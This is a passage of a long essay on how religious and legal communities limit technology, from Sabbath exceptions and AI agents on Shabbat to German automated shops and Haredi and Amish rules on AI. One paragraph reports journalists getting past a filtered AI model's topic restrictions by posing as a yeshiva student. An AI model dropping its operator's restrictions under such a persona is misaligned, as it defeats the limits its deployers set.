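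Rabbis have been much less willing to extend the permission beyond war. The Jerusalem Talmud cites the conquest of Jericho on a Sabbath to explain why a Jew may buy a house in the Land of Israel from a gentile on that day, provided that the gentile writes the contract. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Until it Falls*, Rabbi Abraham Isaac Kook was astonished when someone asked whether a buyer could therefore also break the Sabbath's biblical prohibitions. He allowed buyers to set aside only the lesser restrictions that rabbis had added. During the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, settlers asked Eliyahu Bakshi Doron whether they could risk their lives on dangerous roads as soldiers do in war. He answered that only the government could decide that a war existed.

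### Competition or authority

One could read this history as a case of competition breaking a fixed rule. Mattathias gave survival as his reason for changing the rule, and the permission to fight then grew from repelling an attack to breaking up a siege, and eventually to doing anything victory required. If competition explains the change, a prohibition that rivals can exploit will acquire exceptions wherever they exploit it, until keeping it is no longer a serious disadvantage. People who refuse the exceptions will lose, as the group in the caves did.

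But Jews still keep the Sabbath, and its interpreters have often refused to let an exception spread. This supports a different reading, in which a recognised authority saved the rule by openly excluding the cases that would have destroyed its followers. Such an authority should also be able to limit an exception to the cases its reason covers. The ruling on sieges for money is good evidence that this happened, because it required townspeople to accept a real loss to a rival.

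Authority explains less well how the exception began. Mattathias was a priest from a small town, and nothing in 1 Maccabees suggests that he held a legal office. Goren claimed that Mattathias and his companions had acted as a military court in the field, but Neriya called the idea "ridiculous". The Talmud's passages on sieges and saving life base their permissions on scripture and do not cite Mattathias. His ruling probably took hold because his followers accepted it and then won. The settled authority that later limited the exception took centuries to develop.

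Competition therefore seems to explain why Jews began to fight on the Sabbath and why the permission became so wide in war. Authority better explains why the permission did not spread to trade and farming. Its limits roughly matched what people stood to lose, since the rabbis expected them to give up money for the Sabbath but not their lives. A ban on delegating decisions to AI should likewise be easier to keep where a firm would lose some profit than where a state might lose a war. Firms would then have an incentive to describe commercial rivalry as a matter of survival, so someone else would have to decide when an emergency exists, as Bakshi Doron insisted for war.

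The wording of an exception also matters. A state that let its weapons choose targets only after an enemy's weapons had done so would repeat Mattathias's mistake, because the enemy could gain an advantage in other ways first and decide when the exception began. The rabbis avoided this by basing the exception on danger and letting defenders act even when the danger was uncertain. But this exception is much broader, and anyone who wants to delegate can usually point to a possible danger.

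A soldier who fights on one Sabbath can rest on the next, because the exception ends that night. An exception to a ban on delegating decisions to AI has no natural end, and it can be hard to withdraw once people have lost the skill to make those decisions themselves.

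## The Sabbath and machines that work unattended

The ban on Sabbath work has remained fixed except in war or when life is in danger. But it applies to people, and machines can now do much work unattended. Two thousand years ago, rabbis argued about whether an owner's duty to rest extends to their tools. German judges and legislators have been arguing about much the same question since a supermarket chain opened grocery shops with no staff.

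### A day off for everybody at once

The Sabbath comes every week, whether or not anyone feels tired. It forbids whole categories of work, thirty-nine by the rabbis' count, so nobody has to decide whether a particular job would do harm. The commandment in Exodus covers children, servants, animals and resident foreigners as well as the head of the household. A later verse applies it even during ploughing and harvest, when a day's work is worth most.

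A prohibition costs each person less when it binds everyone. A shopkeeper who closes alone loses customers to the shop next door, but if every shop closes, most of those customers come back the next day. Jews who lived among gentiles had this protection only in trade with one another, and otherwise they bore the loss.

Abraham Joshua Heschel, a Polish-born American rabbi and philosopher, wrote the best-known modern account of the Sabbath's purpose. In *The Sabbath* (1951) he rejected Philo of Alexandria's old defence of the day, that rest sends people back to work with fresh strength. Heschel thought this got the order backwards by making the Sabbath serve the working week. People spend six days using tools to master the world, and in his view the seventh lets them live without mastering anything. He wanted people to keep technology but retain some independence from it by putting its instruments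 down for one day a week.

Philo defends the Sabbath as rest that improves work, so his defence can fail a performance test if somebody finds a machine that achieves the same improvement faster. Heschel values the day for reasons that don't depend on output, so a better machine gives no reason to shorten it.

Two recent Christian proposals apply the idea to AI. In *Faith's answer to AI*, a September 2025 commentary for Religion News Service, the Episcopal priest Michael DeLashmutt argues that machines could give everyone more leisure, but that under the present economic system their efficiency leads to layoffs and the profits go to a few. He asks churches to confront that system and bear witness to an economy of rest and worship, but he does not ask anyone to switch machines off.

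*Agentic AI Isn’t Laborsaving If You Don’t Know How to Sabbath* (Christianity Today, 2026), by the technology scholar A. Trevor Sutton, deals more specifically with AI agents, programs that carry out whole projects without waiting for a person's next instruction. Sutton wants owners to let their agents rest for the owners' own sake, because he thinks people who keep machines producing around the clock never stop wanting more. He cites the fact that the average American married couple spends almost as many hours in paid work as in the 1880s, despite all the labour-saving devices since. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a couple's total can stay level while husbands work fewer paid hours and wives work more.

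Neither writer specifies a common day of rest or a penalty for breaking it. A firm that paused its agents every Sunday would lose a seventh of their working time while its competitors kept theirs running.

### Whether tools must rest

Sutton's position resembles that of the school of Shammai, one of two groups of rabbis who disagreed over Sabbath law in about the first century CE. Sefaria's *You Rest, Your Vessels Work* presents the dispute as recorded in the Mishnah, a legal collection from about 200 CE. The school of Shammai did not allow soaking dye in water on Friday unless the dye would dissolve before sunset, or setting a trap unless it would catch something by then. The school of Hillel allowed both, even though the dye would keep soaking and the trap might close on the Sabbath.

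As *Shabbat 17a-b* (2012) explains, the Bible requires a Jew's animals to rest, and Shammai's school extended this duty to a Jew's tools. The school also cited a verse that tells people to do all their work in six days, and inferred that the work must end by sunset on Friday. According to Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Shabbat 1.5*, Hillel's school applied that verse only to what people do with their own hands. In a note, the translator adds the modern conclusion that Jews may let machines work for them on the Sabbath.

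Shammai's rule was hard to follow because a household needed a lamp and a pot on the fire on Friday night, and both are tools at work. Shammai's school permitted them anyway. According to the Talmud, in the translation on Sefaria, the owner declares the lamp and the pot ownerless before the Sabbath begins, so nobody has a duty to make them rest. The ban on unattended work thus needed a legal fiction even when a household's unattended tools were little more than lamps, ovens and traps. Hadran's *Shabbat 18* adds that both schools let people load the beam of an olive press on Friday.

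Jewish law followed Hillel. *Shabbat 17-18* (2012) quotes a Talmudic passage in which his school permits even a tool that does active work. Sabbath law has since restricted people's own actions without limiting how much their tools do for them.

Some rabbis set a limit based on what the neighbours would notice. According to *Shabbos 1c*, a summary of the Talmud's discussion, Rabbah forbade people to leave a water mill grinding over the Sabbath because anyone who heard it would suspect the owner of working. Rav Yosef attributed the ban to Shammai's view of tools, which would leave Hillel's followers free to run the mill.

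The rabbis were stricter about working through other people. In general, a Jew may not ask a non-Jew to do work on the Sabbath that the Jew may not do. A Jew could hand over a job before the Sabbath if the worker could choose when to do it. Even so, Hadran's text records that the family of Rabban Gamliel, who belonged to the house of Hillel, gave white clothes to a gentile launderer at least three days before the Sabbath.

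The rabbis made an exception for a traveller caught on the road at nightfall with money the Sabbath forbade him to carry. *Babylonian Talmud Shabbat 17b* (Schwartz, 2009) quotes the decree that he should hand his purse to a non-Jewish companion. Elsewhere the Talmud explains that a man will not restrain himself when his money is at stake, so without this permission he would carry the purse himself.

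Modern devices rely on the difference between doing something and arranging for it to happen. The simplest is a timer set on Friday to switch the lights on and off on Saturday. Others use *grama*, or indirect causation, in which a person's act produces its result only through some later event. Live in the Future, a website, describes ovens with a "Sabbath mode" that wait a random time between the press of a button and the change in temperature. It adds that manufacturers override the automatic shut-off meant to prevent fires.

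### Agents left running

An AI agent fits neither the rule for tools nor the rule for people very well. The owner of a dye vat decides on Friday what will happen in it, but an agent may choose on Saturday which email to answer or what to buy. In that respect, running an agent is more like giving instructions to a person. Abraham's *Computer Software as a Sabbath Gentile* includes a question from a reader who understood that Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority of the twentieth century, had ruled that programming a robot counts as telling a gentile to work. On that view, Hillel's permission for tools would not cover an agent.

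Jews still have little guidance on whether AI agents may run on the Sabbath. Dan Friedman, an observant Jew writing in J., a Jewish publication in California, had an agent that collected news articles for him every day. He could find almost nobody to tell him whether to pause it on Saturdays. Daniel Nevins, a rabbi on the Conservative movement's law committee, took up the question early, asking whether Jews are liable for Sabbath labour that machines do on their behalf (Nevins, 2019). In Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (2026), he acknowledged the argument that machines do not have to rest. Dani Pattiz, a student at the Reform movement's seminary, thought that Jews may run an agent if they set it up in advance. But Axios noted that an observant Jew might avoid doing so because it could look like a violation.

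The most detailed answer is *Can I Let My AI Agent Run on Shabbat*, on the website of the Hasidic movement Chabad. It discusses the water mill, then vending machines, which divided rabbis in the early twentieth century. Some objected that a sale on the Sabbath makes the owner a party to business that day. Others replied that the owner had finished acting on Friday and that the customer started the transaction. The second view became the custom, and many people now rely on the same reasoning to keep an online shop open, as long as nobody intervenes during the Sabbath.

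Timers raised another difficulty because they start something new on the Sabbath, whereas the mill was already turning. Rabbis came to accept them largely because so many people used them. Once everyone knew that lights could switch themselves on, a lit window no longer made anyone suspect the householder. The Chabad answer applies the same test to AI. According to it, an agent is difficult to permit while using one for the task is still unusual, and even when agents become common, one that visibly conducts its owner's affairs might spoil the day. The answer advises people to consult a rabbi about their own case.

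Part of this test gets easier to pass as more people delegate, because a ban that depends on suspicion weakens as more neighbours buy the machine, however important the ban's purpose. The question about the character of the day does not weaken in this way, but it is much vaguer. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices?* reports that one topic at a Herzog College symposium in Jerusalem in May 2026 was whether a smart home must rest like "your ox and your donkey". Speakers and audience also discussed whether Sabbath law might come to depend on each person's sense of the day.

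If an agent is left running, an owner who keeps the Sabbath cannot check, correct or stop it for about 25 hours. The rule then restrains the person instead of the machine, which is the opposite of what a limit on delegation needs to do. Product Hunt's *Shabbat.md* describes one informal remedy, in effect a voluntary version of Shammai's rule, in which programmers use a file to tell their coding agents what they may do unsupervised and when they must stop.

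### Germany's shops without staff

Germany requires most shops to close on Sundays. Its constitution kept a clause from the Weimar Constitution of 1919 that protects Sunday as a day of rest from work and of "spiritual elevation". Laura Schmerkotte, in a post for the Law Library of Congress, describes the shop laws that apply this clause. A federal act of 1956 closed shops on Sundays. The states gained the power to make their own rules in 2006, and all 16 have since passed laws. These laws exempt places such as petrol stations and airports, and let other shops open on a few Sundays a year, from three in some states to eight in Berlin.

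In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Berlin's decision to let shops open on the four Sundays before Christmas. *Ladenöffnung an Adventssonntagen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2009), a research note for the federal parliament, explains that the court linked Sunday rest to religious freedom, which legislators have a duty to protect. *Stellungnahmen der Anzuhörenden zur mündlichen Anhörung* (Hessischer Landtag, 2024), a volume of written evidence to the parliament of the state of Hesse, quotes the ruling at length. The court held that a retailer's wish for sales and a customer's wish to shop do not justify an exception. It also held that Sunday protection limits economic thinking and serves people for their own sake, which is close to Heschel's view.

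Tegut, a supermarket chain based in Hesse, tested that limit with automated shops called teos. Bloomberg's *Automated Mini-Markets Could Upend Germany’s Store Closure Laws* describes them as small wooden containers with plants on the roof and about 950 items inside. Customers enter with an app or a bank card and scan their own shopping. By August 2024 Tegut had opened 40 of them in three states. Each needed about 25 hours of human work a week for tasks such as restocking and cleaning.

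The shops made about 30% of their weekly revenue on Sundays, according to Bloomberg, or between 25% and 30% according to Tegut's managing director. They therefore sold about two to two and a half times as much on a Sunday as on an average other day. Sunday sales were probably higher partly because the law kept Tegut's competitors closed.

The city of Fulda ordered Tegut to close the shops on Sundays, and on 22 December 2023 Hesse's highest administrative court upheld the order. According to a summary written for the Hessischer Landtag by Friedrich Kühn, a lawyer advising an alliance of churches and unions, the court accepted that a shop without sales staff achieves the law's aim of protecting workers. But the court reasoned that the law also protects Sunday as a day of rest and spiritual elevation, for the rest of society as well as for people who work in shops.

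Thomas Stäb, the Tegut manager in charge of the shops, called the decision "entirely grotesque" (Prakash, 2024, *A German law protecting Sundays is forcing a supermarket chain to close*). He thought of the shops as walk-in vending machines. Tegut's managing director admitted the company had always known lawyers might disagree. The workaround had failed, so Stäb lobbied Hesse's government for an exception.

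Hesse changed its shop-opening law in July 2024. The bill, Hessischer Landtag's *Drittes Gesetz zur Änderung des Hessischen Ladenöffnungsgesetzes*, let automated shops open around the clock on Sundays if they had no more than 120 square metres of sales space and sold only everyday goods. Nobody may restock them on a Sunday, and the act expires at the end of 2030. Its sponsors called rest from work the core of Sunday protection and argued that a shop without staff doesn't affect it. They also claimed that the shops would promote spiritual elevation, because customers would be more relaxed and older people might meet their neighbours there. Aussiedlerbote's *Teo-Minimarkets in Hessen open again on Sundays* reported that 25 shops that had been closed on Sundays since January could open on Sundays again.

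Some of the objections in the written evidence were practical. The Protestant churches doubted that the shops could run without staff, since somebody has to come when a scanner fails or a customer drops a carton of milk. The services union ver.di argued that theft would create more Sunday work as the shops multiplied. The Catholic bishops' office would have accepted an exception for villages with no other supermarket nearby. Tegut said it would keep its shops in those villages only if they could open on Sundays. It pointed to online retailers such as Amazon, which do their best business on Sundays, and complained that Germans could buy a car online on a Sunday but not eggs from a local shop.

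### How the exception spread

The German trade union confederation, the DGB, predicted that retailers would first exploit the size limit, and that legislators would then widen it and finally abolish it. There is some evidence for the first steps. An early draft in Hesse proposed 100 square metres, and the final act allowed 120. Bavaria allowed 150 in July 2025. Baden-Württemberg, which had previously ignored the teos' opening hours, followed with 150 in February 2026. According to the Allianz für den freien Sonntag Baden-Württemberg (2026), a coalition of churches and unions, the state's retail association was already suggesting 350 or 400. The supermarket group REWE had asked Hesse's parliament, before the act passed, to drop the expiry date or move it to 2035 at the earliest.

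These limits belong to different states, though, and the DGB's prediction would be better supported if one state had widened its own limit. Some authorities have also tightened theirs. Bavaria lets towns shorten the shops' Sunday opening to eight hours, and Regensburg did so after residents complained about noise and litter. One operator with a 23-square-metre shop kept selling outside those hours, and an administrative court refused to suspend the city's order against the operator (VG Regensburg, *Zum Begriff des normativen Ermessens*, 2026). The city had argued that tolerating one offender would give that operator an advantage over those who obeyed and encourage them to ignore the rule too. It added that these shops have no staff to deal with noise or litter.

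The exception does not seem to reflect a wider demand for Sunday shopping. Schmerkotte cites an online survey in which about 74% of participants opposed opening shops on Sundays. They may still have liked a small automated shop in their own village, since about half of rural Germans cannot walk to a grocery. *Offene Geschäfte am Sonntag* (Neumair, 2026) reported that the national retail federation wanted Sunday opening but Bavaria's retail association rejected it.

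Bayerischer Landtag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026) records that opponents challenged parts of Bavaria's act before the state's constitutional court, and that a parliamentary committee unanimously considered the challenge inadmissible or at least unfounded. In July 2026, ver.di took the act to the Federal Constitutional Court as well, according to ntv's *Verdi klagt in Karlsruhe gegen Ladenschlussgesetz* (2026).

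### The reason that remains

Sunday closing used to both spare shop workers from working while other people were free and give everyone the same quiet day. As long as an open shop needed staff, nobody had to decide which purpose mattered more. A shop without staff can open and still satisfy the first purpose, so defenders of the rule have to rely on the second, which is religious or civic and persuades fewer people. Jan Büchel, an economist, told Prakash that the law is meant to let people rest, and questioned the court's decision to protect Sunday as a general concept. Hesse's Social Democrats, traditionally the party of organised labour, co-sponsored the exception.

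The unions did not accept that automation had met their concerns, perhaps partly because Hesse's act favours shops that operate without staff. Kiosks, bakeries and flower shops may open for at most six hours on a Sunday, but an automated shop may open for 24. Kulveit and colleagues had warned that taxes and labour rules already make people more expensive to employ than AI. Hesse's legislators reasoned that machines do not need a day off, and so gave them another advantage over people.

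American evidence suggests that a common day off has effects of its own. In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws on the secular ground that they provided a shared day of rest, but many states later repealed them. Gruber and Hungerman (2008), in *The Church versus the Mall*, used the different repeal dates to compare changes in states that dropped their laws with changes elsewhere. After repeal, people went to church less and gave less money to churches. Gruber and Hungerman found no comparable fall in giving to other organisations, and no sign that religious observance had already been declining before the laws changed. Drinking and drug use rose, but only among people who had been religious, and the gap in heavy drinking between them and others shrank by about half.

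After repeal, people were still free to go to church, but they went less once the shops were open, so the common rule had been supporting the habit. The study concerns ordinary shops, and a few automated groceries would presumably have less effect. It may also not be a secular state's role to encourage churchgoing. But the result counts against the view that people who value a restraint can keep it on their own.

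Bans on delegating decisions to AI are likely to lose one of their justifications in the same way, as better tools resolve doubts about accuracy. Supporters will then have to defend the bans on grounds of accountability and human influence alone. Hesse's judges could enforce Sunday's second purpose only because legislators had already written it into the law. Even so, the state parliament made an exception within seven months. The federal constitution is harder to change, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses. ntv's *DIHK-Präsident will Grundgesetz für mehr Sonntagsöffnungen ändern* (2026) reports that the president of Germany's chambers of commerce proposed an amendment in July 2026 to let shops open every Sunday.

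## Hasidic bans on AI and Amish review of new technology

Hesse's judges could close Tegut's shops because the state would enforce their order. A religious minority has no police to enforce its limits on technology, and members who dislike a rule can leave. Haredi Jews and the Amish have nonetheless limited technology for generations, and both are now dealing with AI. Haredi rabbis have mostly issued prohibitions, while Amish churches ask how each new device would affect the community. Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar, an Israeli scholar who has visited the Amish more than a hundred times, published the first comparative study of the two groups in 2024, according to Chabin's *How an Orthodox Jewish scholar found an unexpected home among the Amish* (2026).

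Haredim follow Jewish law and tradition in their strictest form. Many are Hasidim, who belong to dynasties, each led by a rebbe. The Haredi world has no central governing body, as Byron points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* (2026), so a ruling binds only people who accept the authority of the rabbis who signed it.

### The rulings

On 27 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the rabbinical court of Skver, a Hasidic group based in New Square, New York, forbade its followers to use AI in any form, even by telephone. In its letter, the court called AI "open to all abominations, heresy, and infidelity without limits", in the translation from JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*. According to Cooper (2025), in *Hasidic approaches to AI*, the court seems to have taken AI for something like the internet, because it applied an existing ban on unfiltered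 internet use.

Within days, a member of Chabad, which welcomes technology, had launched Kosher.Chat, a filtered version of ChatGPT. The filter should solve the problem if the problem was the lack of one. Officially, Kosher.Chat gave no authoritative answers on Jewish law, but Cooper notes that it answered such questions anyway.

Two months after the Skver letter, 25 rabbis, including heads of prominent yeshivas (colleges for the study of Jewish law), issued a stricter ruling. They forbade AI chatbots "even if it is necessary for business" and added that "there is no way of making this permissible", according to Israel365 News' *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI* (2023).

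Earlier rulings on the internet had sounded just as final. In January 2000, Sapir recounts, 29 Haredi rabbis banned it as the greatest menace Jewish culture had ever faced. In 2012 about 40,000 men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn it again. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene (*These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*) that the organisers had wanted a total ban but soon saw it was impossible and settled for filters.

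The Hasidic group Karlin-Stolin instead set conditions for using AI from the start. Its guidelines, which Israel National News summarised, let adults use AI briefly to find specific information they need, provided they check that the answer is accurate and agrees with religious values. Nobody may ask it about Jewish law. Teenagers may not use it, even with a parent in the room. If a teenager needs something from an AI system, a parent has to ask the question and pass on whatever is suitable.

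On 4 January 2026, more than a dozen heads of yeshivas and the elders of four Hasidic dynasties met in Lakewood, New Jersey. They were alarmed by services that answer calls and text messages using AI, which make it available on "kosher" phones that have no web browser. According to Yeshiva World News, they agreed to hold a day of prayer and fasting and to promote phones and phone lines that block AI. Commenters on the site were divided. One called AI "crucial in running a business today", and another doubted that yeshivas would turn down donations from money made with it.

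Gur, one of the largest dynasties, set a different rule in February 2026. Its rabbis banned all dialogue with AI, by phone or computer, even for earning a living, and extended the ban to automated customer service. But they allowed some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, if a supervisory centre approves them. Israel National News quotes their explanation that many people have found in AI "a new, available and convenient friend". An image generator that doesn't converse avoids that danger, so the rabbis could allow it without defeating the purpose of the ban.

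In May the Satmar Rebbe, who leads another large dynasty, admitted in an emergency broadcast that families could no longer protect themselves by keeping computers, videos and smartphones out of the house, because any phone could now reach AI. Israel National News reports that he told followers to avoid even kosher phones that give access to AI, and required them to report anyone with a connection to AI to the relevant school or other institution.

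That duty raises the chance of getting caught, and Hasidic schools can impose heavy penalties. Skver's schools made parents accept rules, including filters on mobile phones, or risk their children's expulsion, according to a 2015 newspaper report cited in Shtetl's *Skver bans followers from using artificial intelligence* (2023). But phone calls are harder for neighbours to detect than a television was, because the aerial was visible and the number somebody calls is not.

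### What the rabbis are protecting

The rabbis worry about heresy, sexual content, addiction, family life, study and their own authority. None of their rulings is about humanity losing control of its institutions. Some of their worries would shrink if AI improved. Karlin-Stolin's committee warned that AI invents sources on Jewish law, which is a complaint about performance that a more reliable system would resolve. A working filter would resolve much of the concern in the Skver letter.

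A different argument against AI concerns religious study. Haredi men often remain in yeshivas well into adulthood, and the rabbis at Lakewood hold that toil (*ameilut* in Hebrew) is the point of studying. One leader told Keene that a man who gets a Sabbath talk from AI at the push of a button has missed what is holy about learning, because "It's not just end result. It's the process." Like Heschel's defence of the Sabbath, this argument does not depend on how well the machine performs.

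From a rabbi's point of view, better machines do the most harm to authority. Binyamin Chuta, an Israeli rabbi who rules on questions of Jewish law, expects AI to overcome its present errors. But he told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that it could never be a rabbi "even if it never makes a mistake". He said AI would lay out every opinion and people would pick the easiest, whereas a rabbi gives one answer that even a rich and wise man obeys. The rabbi would keep the formal authority to rule, but real authority would pass to whatever people consulted first. Chuta also applied this to politics, warning that some other form of control would pull people in other directions. This is fairly close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about culture and the state.

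Chabad is enthusiastic about AI but, like the groups that ban it, accepts a fixed prohibition on delegating religious rulings to it. *AI Paskening Halacha*, an article on a Chabad website, argues that the Torah tells people to take their questions to judges living "in your days", so only a living rabbi can permit something doubtful. Chabad representatives asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot on rabbinic texts, but Koppel says it is meant for study and should not replace a rabbi. The rabbis' wider bans also cover advice, and people seem to be breaking those.

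### What people do

In April 2026, the Israeli investigative outlet Shomrim published an article by Lir Spiriton describing a test in a computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The centre's filter had formerly allowed only email and government websites, but now let users reach an AI model instructed to avoid forbidden subjects. Shomrim got past those instructions in a few minutes. Posing as a yeshiva student, it received sympathetic advice about homosexuality, an account of theologies without a God, and encouragement to join the army, a step most Haredi leaders oppose.

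David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative community, told Spiriton that almost everyone there uses ChatGPT. Several of his friends had removed their stricter filters because the filters made AI useless for work. Presumably they also lost protection from the rest of the internet, so the tighter rule restrained them less than a looser one would have. This case fits fairly well with Halac and Yared's result that a society should set weakly enforced limits looser than it would like.

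Work is the recurring reason for exceptions. Keene reports that Haredi communities have come to depend economically on online trade, partly because women can do it from home, and that local leaders accept AI will become an unavoidable part of it. A guide to Hasidic New York had seen an advertisement for an AI seminar in a Hasidic newspaper. In David's community, a rabbi conceded that nobody could still talk of banning the internet, and the head of the yeshiva distinguished using it for a living from using it for shopping. Arutz Sheva's *רב ליטאי* (2026) reports that Rabbi Pinchas Erlanger drew the same distinction at a rally in Tiberias in August 2026, saying that people with permission to use filtered internet for work may not use it to read the news or shop. The exception is clear, but the permitted and forbidden uses happen on the same screen.

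The only figures come from a survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, who found in 2025 that 94% of her ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly and that two-thirds asked it about Jewish law. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Times of Israel report, calls the survey informal, and people who answer questions about AI are probably more likely than their neighbours to use it. The same article quotes the founder of Technology Awareness Group, which installs filters for Haredi customers, as admitting that nobody can yet control AI effectively. It also mentions a customer in Brooklyn who asked the group to remove the AI assistant from his WhatsApp, so some people want to comply.

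This is journalism, so it overrepresents people who are willing to talk. Spiriton's fullest account comes from Malki, a 21-year-old who consulted AI while deciding to leave her Hasidic community. A man who heard the Gur letter and quietly stopped using chatbots would be unlikely to appear in an article. Tsuria's survey also predates the Lakewood, Gur and Satmar statements, and nobody seems to have measured use before and after a ruling. Still, the reporting makes it likely that bans fail first where people need AI to earn money. The rabbis of the Talmud expected townspeople to give up money for the Sabbath, and the 25 rabbis and Gur ask for a similar sacrifice, but most of the other rulings allow some use of AI for work.

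### How an Amish church decides

The Amish are Christians in the Anabaptist tradition, which baptises adults instead of infants. They live in 32 American states and four Canadian provinces, according to the University of Chicago Divinity School. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, told Michigan Public (2013) that they see life as a pilgrimage to heaven and fear becoming too involved in the world.

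Each Amish church makes its own decisions about technology. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), an excerpt from a New York Magazine article by Erik German, puts the number of these churches in the country at some 2,600. That works out at about 150 people per church, children included. *The Amish* (2013), by Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt, describes how they decide. Each church district has a code of conduct, the *Ordnung*, much of it unwritten. Its bishop, ministers and deacon, who are ordinary members chosen by lot, discuss anything new and usually find out what neighbouring districts are doing. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members meet and affirm the code. A serious disagreement can delay communion. Members who break their baptismal promises and won't repent face shunning, but young people who leave before baptism do not.

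The telephone is the standard example. Diane Zimmerman Umble tells its history in *Holding the Line* (1996). Some Amish families in Pennsylvania installed telephones early in the twentieth century, and around 1910 church leaders told them to take the telephones out. But people still needed to call a doctor or a vet, so districts came to accept a shared telephone in a shed some way from the house. McKay and McKay (2021), in *Use Technology Like the Amish*, call these sheds phone shanties. Members get most of the practical benefit with little change to the household, because a telephone in a shanty can't interrupt supper and is too inconvenient to replace visits to neighbours.

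The Amish churches judged the telephone by its likely effect on family and community life. By that test a better telephone may be worse, since people would use it more. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems reports that church leaders gave a related reason for caution, that new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose. A fixed prohibition on telephones would have ruled out the phone shanty too, while a performance threshold would have allowed telephones in the home as soon as they worked better than letters.

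The procedure also solves part of the problem in the ten-firm model, because a district decides for everyone at once. The people who decide have to live with the result, so they have reason to count the whole loss. They also know one another, so they can judge the effects.

Amish districts reach different decisions about the same technology. Allen Hoover makes a restricted computer with a word processor and design software for businesses run by the Amish and similar "Plain" churches. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells perhaps 400 a year. People queued to see it when he first showed it at a trade fair, but some communities banned it for being too similar to an ordinary computer.

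### Business and AI in Holmes County

Business is putting this system under pressure. Amish families are large and farmland is scarce, so many young people take jobs or start businesses, where they encounter the internet, as Peaceful Societies (2017) described in Pennsylvania. Michigan Public reported in 2013 that the Amish were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them were running businesses.

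German visited Holmes County, Ohio, which has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. Daniel Wengerd, a minister there, helped his church decide to forbid smartphones and social media but allow flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and filtered internet access. His relative Ian Wengerd runs a metalworking firm with about 30 staff and uses chatbots there. He said that with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." Harrison Dupré notes in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that the men German met use AI almost entirely at work. John Wengerd, who is 19, said he couldn't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he has no device for it at home.

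The boundary between work and home limits AI use roughly as the shanty limited telephone use, but it already has gaps. Daniel Wengerd used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine's note. Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone to research an excavator for his employer. He openly used the same route that alarmed the rabbis at Lakewood.

Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than one in ten of those have tried generative AI so far. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* puts this at no more than a couple of thousand people in a settlement of about 40,000. German's article deals mainly with one enterprising family, so it shows what a permissive church may accept rather than what most churches accept. No church has yet had time to see how chatbots affect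 its members, which is what its review is supposed to judge.

### Do costly rules make a group stronger?

The Amish are growing quickly despite all this. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated that there were about 178,000 Amish people in North America in 2000 and a little over 400,000 in 2024. That is growth of about 3.4% a year, which doubles the population roughly every two decades. Scholars generally estimate that about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults.

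The economist Laurence Iannaccone offered an explanation of how burdensome rules might help a congregation, most fully in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994). A congregation depends on what its members put into it, such as time, money and enthusiasm. Half-committed members enjoy the result but contribute little, which makes the group worse for everyone else. The church can't easily measure enthusiasm, but it can demand a visible sacrifice, such as wearing odd clothes or giving up cars. Such a demand is harder on half-committed members, because more of their life is outside the group.

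Suppose a group has 50 members who give it ten hours a week and 50 who give two, and that each member's benefit from belonging equals the average number of hours given, which is 6. The group then bans smartphones. Each committed member loses 2 from the ban, but each of the others loses 11, because their jobs and friends are mostly outside the group. The less committed members leave, since even a group that averaged ten hours would give them a benefit of only 10. The average rises to 10, so each remaining member gets 8 after subtracting the loss from the ban. This is more than the original 6 only because the others left.

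Iannaccone's evidence came mainly from surveys of American denominations. Members of stricter denominations went to church more, gave more money despite lower incomes, and had more of their close friends in the congregation. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested a related theory in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using records of 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices, but secular communes did not. This casts doubt on whether a company or government agency could become more cohesive by giving up AI.

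Critics doubt that strictness makes churches strong. Committed people may choose strict rules, or strict churches may have other advantages. Gerald Marwell titled his 1996 reply to Iannaccone *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*. The strongest evidence against strictness as a cause, at least of growth, came from Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde in 2001. They attributed about three-quarters of the rise of conservative Protestant churches in the United States, relative to mainline ones, to women in conservative churches having more children and starting earlier.

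That criticism is fairly strong for the Amish, who attract very few converts. If each couple has six children, the group keeps its size if two of them stay. With 85% staying, it grows to about two and a half times its size in a generation, but it would still grow by half if only 50% stayed. Growth is therefore weak evidence that the rules work. Retention is better evidence, but family ties, a short education and the prospect of shunning may contribute to it as much as any limit on machines.

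AI may also weaken this mechanism. A demanding rule drives out half-committed members only if others can see who breaks it. Everybody notices a car in an Amish yard, but a Hasid who consults a chatbot on a plain phone at night can stay in the community while he bears almost none of the burden the rule is supposed to impose. Malki lived this way during her last months in her community.

### Survival inside a larger society

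Both groups also depend on countries that do not share their rules, so neither has had to find out whether it could feed, heal and defend itself under its own. The Amish are pacifists whom the American armed forces defend. Congress exempted them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed them to end their children's schooling at around 14. Eli Berman's *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000) found that about 60% of Haredi men of prime working age in Israel were studying in yeshivas instead of working, supported by state subsidies and deferment of military service. Berman argued that the subsidies led Haredim to demand even more sacrifice of one another.

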